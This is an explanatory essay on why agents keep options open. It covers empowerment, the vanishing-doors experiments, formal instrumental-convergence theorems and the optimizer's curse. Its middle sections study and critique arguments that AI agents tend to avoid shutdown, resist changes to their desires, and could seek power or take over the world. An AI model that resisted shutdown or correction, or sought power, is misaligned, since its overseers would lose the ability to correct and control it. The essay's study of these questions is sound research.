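In other settings the same behaviour is an advantage. Klyubin and colleagues point out that if all actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten the agent, its empowerment drops to zero, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid predators. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) extends this to any path that is likely to leave the agent with fewer options. But a Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, giving up all its empowerment to do what evolution shaped it to do. Salge and colleagues suggest only that organisms act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, so the salmon's behaviour doesn't contradict their claim.

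Even without a pit, the rule can get in the way. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent following it may stay in a small area with many states to switch between. And any goal will use up some empowerment, because, as *Active Inference* (2026) observes, an agent that picks its actions to meet an objective has fewer ways of acting left. The title of the 2005 paper already contains the necessary qualification. Empowerment is a way of choosing when all else is equal, and having a goal usually means that all else is not equal. (Alexander Turner's later measure of power averages over possible goals instead of counting futures.)

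The rule is more promising as preparation for a goal that the agent doesn't have yet. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, first trained agents in a grid world by rewarding them for reaching cells with high empowerment, then gave them a particular cell to reach. With a horizon of 32 steps, an agent could get from almost any cell to almost any other, so nearly all cells scored the same and the measure gave no guidance. Schneider and colleagues therefore added up empowerment over many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones. They report that agents trained this way needed less data to learn their later tasks, but the researchers leave larger and more complex environments to future work.

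### Paying for doors

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people did better at a control task when they had more empowerment, and associated low empowerment with frustration. The extra control was useful to those people. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) studied what people do when extra options are of little or no use to them.

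Their subjects played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid a random sum of a few cents, and moving to another room used up a click. For some players, all three doors stayed available. For others, a door shrank with every click they made elsewhere and vanished for good after 15, unless they restored it by clicking on it in time.

In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and every room paid an average of 3 cents a click. Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms 16.7 times, while the others changed 7.5 times. They gave up 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, compared with 8% for the others. But nobody had told the players that the rooms paid the same, so they had good reason to look around, and Shin and Ariely don't treat the lost earnings as evidence of irrationality.

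The next experiment, with 105 people, tested whether ignorance was the explanation. Some players got a practice round, and others learned at the start that all three rooms had the same average. For someone who knows this and only wants money, the other two rooms have no option value. Players with more information changed rooms less overall, but Shin and Ariely found no significant evidence that the information weakened the effect of vanishing doors. Across all the groups, players whose doors could vanish gave up on their first room at about their 27th click, while the others did so by about their 10th.

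Perhaps the players didn't notice that a lost click meant lost money. In a third experiment, with 86 people, some also had to pay 3 cents each time they changed rooms. Players whose doors could vanish still moved 13.3 times, compared with 5.4 for the rest. Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of a move, but their table gives an average of 10 cents a click for this experiment, which would make the increase 30%.

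The last experiment, with 91 people, tested why players paid to keep doors open. Some players could bring back a vanished door for free, for 6 cents or for 30 cents, depending on their group. When revival was free, a vanished door was as available as a permanent one, so a player who wanted flexibility had no reason to keep it from vanishing. Yet players with free revival moved 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were avoiding the loss of a door more than they were trying to keep a choice. With only about 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences between the three prices. The gap between free revival and permanent doors is better evidence, since a purely rational player would treat the two the same way.

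Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, replicated the basic effect with 63 students playing slot machines in imaginary casinos. Under ordinary conditions, students whose rooms could close moved 8.9 times on average, and the others moved 5.5 times. The effect was largest when students had heard a false rumour that a machine would pay less the longer they used it. Neth and colleagues argue that the habit is adaptive where resources run out, because a foraging animal, for example, will need somewhere else to go. That may explain where the habit comes from, but it didn't help these students. Those who moved more earned no more per play, and each move cost them about 55 points.

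People don't cling to every option, though. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) had 32 people play a game with nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms gave the same average reward, players tended to keep four to six of them open until the end, even though one would have been enough. When some rooms gave an average of five points a click and others three or one, players kept only one to three rooms open. Each group had just eight people, but the pattern suggests that people give up an option more easily when they can tell it is worse than another.

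## Do most goals favour keeping options open?

We know that the players who paid to keep doors open in a computer game wanted money, so we can tell that the extra rooms were of little use to them. Often, though, we have to predict what an agent will do without knowing what it wants. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some means, such as keeping options open, serve a wide range of final goals. If it is true, we may be able to predict some choices just from how an agent's options are arranged.

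Suppose a driver comes to a fork in a one-way road. The left branch leads to one town, Ashby. The right branch leads to three towns (Brook, Cole and Dunn), and she can choose among them later if she goes right. She will settle in the best town she can still reach, but we know nothing about her tastes. If we draw each town's value to her independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, and each of the four towns is equally likely to be her favourite. So her favourite is on the right with probability 3/4. If there were $n$ towns on the right, the probability would be $n/(n+1)$.

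The other quarter of possible goals favour turning left. A driver who wants to live near her mother in Ashby should turn left however many towns are on the right. Monotonicity holds for every goal, but the result of the count doesn't, because turning right rules out Ashby and so neither option set contains the other. If a link road ran from the right branch to Ashby and cost nothing to use, the right branch would contain everything on the left, and no goal would favour turning left.

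### Counting goals when rewards come over time

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results of this kind for agents that act over many steps. They had in mind reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding what they do. They modelled the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there.

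The agent also discounts future rewards, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full amount, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

To work out a policy's value, we only need to know how often the agent will visit each state when following it. If $f(s')$ is the expected number of visits to state $s'$, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards, the policy's value is $\sum_{s'} f(s') R(s')$. Turner and colleagues therefore treat the patterns of visits that an agent can bring about from a state as its options there. In a dead end, its only option is to stay for ever.

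They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the value of an optimal policy that starts in state $s$. Then the power of $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big],$$

where the average runs over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, which stops the measure from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

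If each state's reward is drawn independently between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only collect that state's reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a neighbouring state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Empowerment, which counts distinguishable futures, would be zero in the dead end whatever the agent's goal, but POWER depends on which goals are averaged. If every goal placed the only reward in the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER of any state.

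So Turner and colleagues needed a claim that would hold whatever distribution of goals they began with. They got one by *relabelling*, which means keeping the same list of rewards but changing which state gets which. A statement is true for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if it passes the following test for every reward function we might start from. Among all of its relabellings, at least as many must favour the statement as oppose it. (They apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions.)

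We can do the test by hand for the fork if we consider only the four towns and ignore what the driver passes on the way.

| Values to share out among the towns | Relabellings | Right is better | Left is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Turning right passes in every row, but "most" here means "at least as many for as against", which is weaker than the usual meaning. In the last row, only one relabelling in four makes turning right strictly better, because a driver who would be happy in any of three towns can usually reach one of them by turning either way.

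The theorem on keeping options open compares two actions, such as turning right and turning left. It has two conditions:

1. The options after turning right contain a copy of the options after turning left. In other words, some swap of states turns every pattern of visits available on the left into one available on the right.
2. From the fork, the agent can reach the states on the two branches only by taking one of these two turnings, or an action with exactly the same effect as one of them.

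If both conditions hold, turning right is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. If the right branch also offers something extra that is the single best option for some goal, the same claim is false for turning left, so the two branches are not tied. In a companion result, if the first condition holds and the agent cannot get back to the fork after turning left, turning right leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals.

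The proof starts with any goal for which left is strictly better, which at the fork means that Ashby is worth more than each of the other towns. Swapping the values of Ashby and Brook gives a new goal for which the best town is on the right, so right is strictly better. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so every goal that favours left has its own partner that favours right.

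A copy must also match in timing. Suppose the three towns on the right lie one step farther away than Ashby, and the extra step gives no reward. If the towns' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, going right is better with probability $3\gamma/4$, which is 67.5% at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 45% at $\gamma = 0.6$. An agent in a hurry, like the one that must deliver milk as soon as possible, may do better on the branch with fewer options.

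Turner and colleagues can cover many more environments when agents care only about their average reward in the long run, because the timing of rewards then doesn't matter. They show that such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run patterns if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and neither shares states with the other patterns the agent might settle into. So if an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, it tends not to stay in any particular one. In the video game Pac-Man, suppose turning left means running into a ghost and ending the game, while turning right leaves thousands of long-run patterns available. Turning right is then better for most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. They conclude that these agents tend to avoid being shut down in environments that represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave.

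The long-run result is about where an agent ends up, so a robot that tends not to stay for ever in the middle of a room may still cross it. Turner and colleagues also give an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many.

### Agents that do not choose optimally

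All of this assumes an agent that follows an optimal policy, which few real agents do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They require only that the decision-maker be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing some parameter can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

One of the paper's examples is a decision-maker with no goals. It takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number retargets it from A to B, and it picks B at five of the six settings. A decision-maker that picks A whatever the number is can't be retargeted, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For decision-makers that qualify, the conclusion has the same form as before: under most parameter settings, they pick something from the larger set of outcomes.

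In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) adds that this work puts a lower limit on the strength of the tendency. When more power is at stake, a greater proportion of parameter settings lead the decision-maker to seek it. Turner also points out that useful methods of training AI systems are often retargetable. That is unsurprising, since a method that produced the same behaviour whatever its designers rewarded would be of little use to them.

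In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar narrowed the set of goals from all reward functions to those consistent with the rewards an agent had received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they found that an agent with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. These goals are closer to the ones a trained agent might have, but the result still depends on an assumption about how likely each one is.

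### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney objects that such theorems assume too much about the agent's goals. In a Markov decision process, the agent adds up rewards from separate moments, so it can't simply want its last year to be better than its first. His own framework allows any utilities over a finite set of final outcomes. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, and each available strategy gives it a *lottery*, a list of the outcomes with their probabilities. For a given goal, a branch of the tree is as good as the best lottery the agent can get there.

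Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by supposing that a random process generates the agent's utilities. He puts three conditions on the process. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how probable the assignment is, every region of possible utilities with positive volume must have positive probability, and the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero. He does not assume that the utilities are independent.

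He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a ranking of branches. Convergence is weak if a random agent that breaks ties at random is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked of two branches as the lower-ranked one, strict if it is more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. Each condition has to hold for every random process that meets the three conditions above. In his first four propositions, he applies this test to four definitions of when one branch gives more power than another.

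| | A branch gives more power if its lotteries | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | include all those on the other branch, and more | Strict, not absolute |
| Proposition 2 | surround those on the other branch in every direction | Absolute |
| Proposition 3 | include all those on the other branch, and more, after a relabelling of outcomes | Weak, not strict |
| Proposition 4 | surround those on the other branch in every direction, after a relabelling of outcomes | Strict, not absolute |

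Proposition 1 combines monotonicity with a tie-breaking rule. If the agent's best lottery is on the smaller branch, the agent is indifferent between the two branches and tosses a coin. For some goals, one of the extra lotteries on the larger branch is better than anything on the smaller branch. These goals have positive probability, so the agent chooses the larger branch with probability above one half.

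In Proposition 2, the agent can always do a little better on the more powerful branch, because it can take whatever lottery it would have picked on the other branch and shift some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney points out that such an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful branch. He suggests that all-purpose resources such as money might give this kind of power, although assuming that they help with every end is an idealisation.

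The fork in the road falls under Proposition 3, because if we relabel Ashby as Brook, the right branch offers everything the left does. As we saw, right is usually the better choice at the fork, but Tarsney shows that more power of this kind need not make a branch more likely to be chosen. Suppose one branch gives outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6. The other branch lets the agent choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the names of the first two outcomes, the first branch's lottery becomes one of the pair, so the second branch has more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first branch, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. The two preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have taken the second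 branch anyway.

The stronger requirement in Proposition 4 rules this out. Suppose one branch gives an 80% chance of outcome 1 and a 10% chance of each of the other two. The second branch starts with an 80% chance of outcome 2 and lets the agent adjust all three probabilities slightly. An agent that wants only outcome 1 will still take the first branch, so not every goal favours the second. But an agent that likes outcomes 1 and 2 almost equally will take the second branch because it can adjust the probabilities, and these cases make the second branch the more likely choice overall.

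Most real choices close off some possibilities while keeping others open, and Tarsney concedes that the rankings in Propositions 1 and 2 will rarely if ever apply to them exactly. Proposition 5 is that no measure of power can rank every pair of branches and also predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to take.

The proof compares two branches that give the agent different kinds of power. With three outcomes, the first branch lets the agent eliminate any one, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

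| Utilities of the three outcomes | Eliminate one | Raise one to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent with the first set of utilities eliminates the one bad outcome and is sure to get a good one. An agent with the second set raises the chance of the one good outcome. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change either choice, because the agent can pick which outcome to eliminate or make more likely. So a random agent will almost certainly choose the power to eliminate if nearly all goals resemble the first set, and the power to raise if nearly all resemble the second. Both populations of goals can meet all of Tarsney's conditions, so any ranking of the two branches would be wrong for one population.

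If the worst outcome has a utility of 0, the best 1 and the middle one $x$, eliminating the worst gives an expected utility of $(1+x)/2$, and making the best more probable gives $3/5 + x/5$. These are equal at $x = 1/3$, so elimination is better for an agent whose middle outcome is more than a third of the way from worst to best. If the utilities are independent and uniform, this is true of two thirds of goals. Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible. Such an agent mainly wants protection from the worst cases, while one that is hard to please mainly wants the few outcomes it likes to become more probable.

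This problem disappears for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and by continuity nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having it and pursuing power can deprive them of a quiet private life.

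### Later choices compared with chance

The driver was likely to turn right because she could choose her town later. Suppose instead that a lottery determines the town, with Brook, Cole and Dunn equally likely. The right branch still leads to three towns, but it may no longer have an advantage. Gallow proved a general result about such cases, in which the agent makes one choice and chance determines the rest.

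Gallow asks what an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia would do if we knew nothing about her desires. Gallow assumes that the values she places on different ways the world could be are independent and have the same mean, and that each value is as likely to be a given amount above the mean as below it. Proposition 3 of *Instrumental Divergence* is that, in any one-off choice, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the other way round, so at the fork with the lottery she has a 50% chance of turning right.

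These even odds depend on symmetry around the mean. If one of the four towns is worth 1 and the others nothing, with each equally likely to be the good one, the lottery is better three times in four, because Ashby is usually worthless. If one town is worth nothing and the others 1, going to Ashby is better three times in four. Tarsney's conditions allow populations of goals close to either case, so they don't guarantee even odds.

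Two of Gallow's other propositions show how little we can rule out. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second (Proposition 1). If Sia can also care about which act she performs, every available act is the single best one for infinitely many desires (Proposition 2). She might, for example, prefer a gamble to a sure thing because she would rather not know what is coming.

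With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose one than another even though every pair is evenly matched. An act that leads to one outcome for certain inherits the full spread of values that outcome might have. An act that could lead to any of several outcomes averages their values, so its own value tends to lie closer to the middle. The sure act is therefore more likely to be the best of the bunch, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow proves in Proposition 4 that if desires follow a normal distribution, the chance that Sia chooses an act increases as the act leaves less to chance. The measure of this is

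$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if she performs act $A$. A certain outcome scores 1, while three equally likely ones score about 0.58. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the effect can be modest. Proposition 5 sets a floor, since with $n$ acts to choose from, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen. For three acts that is 25%. Propositions 4 and 5 both assume, like Proposition 2, that Sia can care about which act she performs.

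Keeping options open matters only when Sia has more than one choice to make. Suppose she sees one prize a day for four days. On each of the first three days, she can take the prize and end the game or wait for the next one. On the last day, she must take the prize. Decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent handles such a sequence. A *resolute* agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent works out what it will choose later and chooses now on that basis.

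If Sia is resolute and her desires follow a normal distribution, the four plans are equally likely to be best, and three of them begin by waiting. If she is sophisticated, she compares the first prize with the best of the other three, which is better three times in four. Both versions of Sia wait with probability 3/4, as at the fork, although Gallow cautions that the two effects need not be the same size in general. So, all else being equal, Sia is biased towards acts that allow her more choices later. For the resolute agent, "all else" includes how much the plans leave to chance.

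Gallow finds a similar bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or swap them for desires that will make her take the first prize. She may also care whether her desires change. Keeping her desires then allows two possible outcomes, while changing them allows only one. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, keeping her desires is better with probability 2/3.

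The bias is towards acts that allow more choices, even though such acts can endanger the agent. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six risk of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, up to ten times in total. She has eleven plans, one for stopping at each of the ten points and one for never stopping, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If Sia were equally likely to adopt any plan and stuck to it, she would probably pull the trigger. Gallow also warns against treating "more likely than the alternatives" as if it meant "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

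### What counting goals can tell us about behaviour

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems do not support the fear that AI agents will seize power from humanity. Like Gallow, he distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. For example, he would find money very useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

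This objection works against Bostrom's inference from usefulness to pursuit, but not against the theorem on keeping options open. That theorem concerns which action is optimal under a reward function that already includes everything the agent cares about. It counts a goal that heavily penalises robbing banks, with the penalty included. But it also counts every relabelling of that goal, including those that move the penalty to staying at home, and whether it should count these is a separate question. The result about POWER is more vulnerable to the objection, since it shows only that one position would be more useful than another.

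Thorstad also objects that the fear requires agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The theorems don't answer this objection, because they do not establish how far an agent would go. Turner and colleagues prove that certain agents tend to avoid shutdown, but they only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at others' expense. Turner goes further in the dissertation and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Getting from the theorem to this prediction requires assuming that taking over is the branch with more options, and that getting there doesn't set back the agent's own goals too much.

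One agent's power does not always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each meekly accept any suggestion, which gives every one of them absolute power over the toppings.

Thorstad also objects by changing an example from Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter one of two small rooms or shut down, and shutdown is a single state. He replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. He argues that either designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, we shouldn't have attached so much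 importance to shutdown being only one state.

The theorem does imply this, and the example shows how much the count depends on the way we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the rooms offer three places to settle and Dreamland offers 97. If a patient agent's values for all hundred are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the agent enters Dreamland 97% of the time. If it values all 97 dreams alike, Dreamland is effectively one of four outcomes, and the agent enters 25% of the time. The theorem is true in both cases, but applying it requires knowing which differences the agent is likely to care about.

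Dreamland is not a counterexample to results that depend only on one choice leaving open every outcome that another does. If an agent outside could enter Dreamland whenever it wished, staying outside would keep every dream available along with everything else, and Proposition 1 of Tarsney's paper would apply however we counted the dreams. In Thorstad's version the agent can't do this, because entering a room closes off Dreamland for good. Tarsney's argument about survival also relies on this kind of inclusion. He assumes that a living agent could, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have followed its death, which he admits is an idealisation.

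Thorstad's most general objection is that relabelling reveals little about how a given agent will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Some relabelling of his values would reverse that preference, but that doesn't mean he helps her by luck. His upbringing and capacity for moral learning made the relabelled values very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would create many more relabellings that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely to commit a crime.

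Turner and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The objection does not refute the theorem, but it does mean that a result about most reward functions may not apply to most agents we are likely to meet.

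The fork gives an idea of how much knowledge it takes to outweigh the count. Suppose the driver's parents tried to give her a love of Ashby, and succeeded with probability $p$. If they failed, her tastes are random. She then turns left with probability

$$p + \frac{1-p}{4},$$

which is more than one half if $p$ is more than 1/3. Even with 999 towns on the right, she would probably turn left if $p$ were at least 1/2. But a reliable upbringing of this sort still leaves a real chance that she turns right, and for some purposes that chance is what matters. Tarsney remarks that even odds of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI agent would be more than enough to worry about.

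## Do imperfect choosers do worse with more options?

The driver who turned right at the fork can still reach three towns, but the choice helps her only if she can tell which one she will like. If she judges towns badly, she may settle in the wrong one, and if she inspects all three first, she uses time and petrol. So the conditions of accurate choice and no cost can fail even for a single agent whose goals never change and whose options don't affect anyone else.

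Suppose an agent has option A, which is worth 10 for certain, and we add option B, which is really worth 8. The agent can't see what B is worth. It has only an estimate, which is equally likely to come out at 14 or at 2. The estimate is right on average, but an agent that trusts it takes B whenever it comes out at 14, and so gets

$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 10 = 9.$$

Without B, the trusting agent would have got 10. An agent that knows the estimate is uninformative keeps A and still gets 10. B's expected utility is 8 whatever the estimate, so the trusting agent chooses inaccurately, much as Ines did when she added up her walking times wrongly.

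More options like B make the problem worse. If there are $n$ of them with independent errors, at least one looks better than A with probability $1 - 1/2^n$. The trusting agent's average falls to 8.5 with two and 8.25 with three, and approaches 8 as $n$ grows.

But an agent can gain from an extra option even if the estimate it relies on is wrong more often than right. Suppose the estimate gives B's true value with probability $q$, and that otherwise B is worth 8 as before. An agent that takes B when the estimate is 14 now averages $9 + 3q$, which is more than 10 if $q$ is above 1/3.

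### The optimizer's curse

Whenever the trusting agent takes B in the original example, it expects 14 and gets 8. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent should expect this kind of disappointment even if none of its estimates is biased, because the option with the highest estimate is often one that the agent has overestimated.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The gap widens as options are added, and the paper puts it at about two standard deviations for thirty options.

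But this agent hasn't chosen badly, because all three options are worth the same. It can choose badly only if their true values differ, and its disappointment is then smaller. Smith and Winkler calculated both effects for three options with evenly spaced true values.

| Gap between one true value and the next | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
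| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

(The disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the right number.)

If the true values in the row with a gap of 1 are −1, 0 and 1, an agent that goes by its raw estimates gets about 0.7 on average. It would get 1 if left with only the best option, but 0 if left with only the middle one. A restriction therefore helps this agent only if whoever imposes it is better than the agent at telling which option is best.

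Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the estimates before comparing them, using Bayes' rule. In the simplest case, this means pulling each estimate $x$ towards $\mu$, the average value of options of that kind:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \mu + w(x - \mu), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors. If they are equal, $w$ is 1/2, and an estimate of 14 for an option from a group averaging 8 becomes 11. In the original example, options like B are always worth 8, so $\tau^2$ and $w$ are both zero and the corrected estimate is 8 whatever the raw estimate was.

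The agent needs values for $\mu$ and $\tau^2$. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate this average and spread from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a note by a statistician, observes that both Smith and Winkler's paper and the statistician's own paper on the problem, published a year later, use this method.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that Smith and Winkler don't explicitly ask whether the correction leads to better decisions. It doesn't if every estimate is equally reliable and the options come from the same group. All the estimates then shrink toward the group's average by the same fraction, so the agent chooses the same option but expects less from it. But suppose the group averages 8, and the agent has a careful estimate of 12 for one option ($w = 0.9$) and a rough estimate of 14 for another ($w = 0.3$). The corrected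 estimates are 11.6 and 9.8, so the agent should take the first option, even though its original estimate was lower. The correction matters most when an option set has just grown, because agents usually know least about the newest options.

If an agent corrects its estimates properly, the corrected estimates are expected utilities given what it knows, and adding options can't lower the highest one. But an agent can correct too little or too much. If it assumed every new option was average, it would be safe from B, but it would also miss any new option that really was worth 14.

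### The cost of finding out

Agents can improve their estimates by trying things, but each trial takes up a turn. Suppose Tom is working in a town for $T$ days and has lunch at a café that is worth 10 to him each day. A new café opens. It is worth 14 a day with probability $p$ and 6 otherwise, and one lunch there will tell him which. If it is good, he gains 4 every day. If it is bad, he loses 4 once and goes back to the old café. Trying it changes his expected total by

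$$4pT - 4(1-p) = 4p(T+1) - 4,$$

which is positive if $p$ is greater than $1/(T+1)$. If he is there for only one day, the new café needs a better than even chance of being good. If he is staying for nine days, a 10% chance is the break-even point, and for 99 days it is 1%. So an option that is probably worse can be well worth trying if there is enough time left to use it.

Often one trial isn't enough to judge an option, because the results vary. Mathematicians call choosing among such options a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. An agent has $K$ untested options and $T$ trials, with at least as many trials as options. Each trial gives a random reward between 0 and 1, and each option has a fixed average reward that the agent doesn't know. The agent's loss is how much less reward it gets than it would have by using the best option every time.

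To detect that one option is better than the rest by $\varepsilon$, the agent needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials of each, or $K/\varepsilon^2$ in all. With only $T$ trials, it can't reliably detect a lead smaller than about $\sqrt{K/T}$. In the worst case the best option leads by about that much, and the agent misses out on the lead in a large share of its trials. Its total loss is then about

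$$T \times \sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}.$$

In the worst case, the loss of the best learning methods grows with the square root of the number of options, and no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Four times as many options therefore doubles the worst-case loss.

Whether the extra options are worth it depends on how good the best of them is and how long the agent can use it. Leaving the constant aside, going from 4 options to 16 raises the worst-case loss per trial from 0.2 to 0.4 if there are 100 trials, but only from 0.02 to 0.04 if there are 10,000. With 100 trials, the agent can guarantee itself a higher average if the best new option beats the old best by more than 0.2. With 10,000 trials, it only has to beat the old best by more than 0.02.

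This loss is relative to an agent that knew the best option from the start, so it doesn't mean the agent would have done better with fewer options. A new café does Tom no harm if he ignores it. He is worse off only if he tries new places when he shouldn't. Suppose nine cafés open, each with a 5% chance of being good, and he feels he must try one on each of his nine days. He will average 6.4 a lunch instead of 10.

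### Searching and shortlists

The same thing happens when an agent can learn an option's exact value by looking at it, but looking takes effort. Suppose Priya wants to rent a flat. Each flat's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the time and effort of each viewing subtract 2 points.

| What Priya does | Average value of her flat | Average cost of viewing | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
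| Views all of 3 flats | 75 | 6 | 69 |
| Views all of 30 flats | 96.8 | 60 | 36.8 |
| Views 6 of 30 flats and takes the best | 85.7 | 12 | 73.7 |
| Views flats until one is worth at least 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 |

(The last row assumes that she doesn't run out of flats. With thirty on the market, the chance that none is worth 80 is about one in 800.)

Someone looking for a flat does worse with thirty to choose from than with three if she insists on seeing them all, but better if she knows when to stop. She should take the first flat that scores at least 80. At 80, another viewing has a 20% chance of finding a better flat, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain is 2 points, which only just makes up for the trouble of the viewing. The economist Herbert Simon described a rule of this form in 1955, in which the chooser takes the first option that is good enough, and called it satisficing. *Can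 There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) lists it among several simple rules that people use to cope with large selections.

If an agent picked six of the thirty flats at random and showed Priya only those, her net result would double if she was going to view everything, but it wouldn't improve if she already knew when to stop. A shortlist from someone who knows both the flats and her tastes can help her even if she knows when to stop. If it contains three flats, including the best of the thirty, she gets 96.8 − 6 = 90.8, which is more than she could get by searching alone. She can get this benefit without giving up the other 27 flats. They make her worse off only if she can't avoid them, for example because she has to scroll past them to find the three.

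### What the choice-overload experiments measured

Psychologists have tested whether real people do badly with large selections. In the best-known experiment, which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, shoppers at an upscale grocery store came across a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Anyone who stopped got a coupon for a dollar off a jar. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of its visitors used the coupon, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

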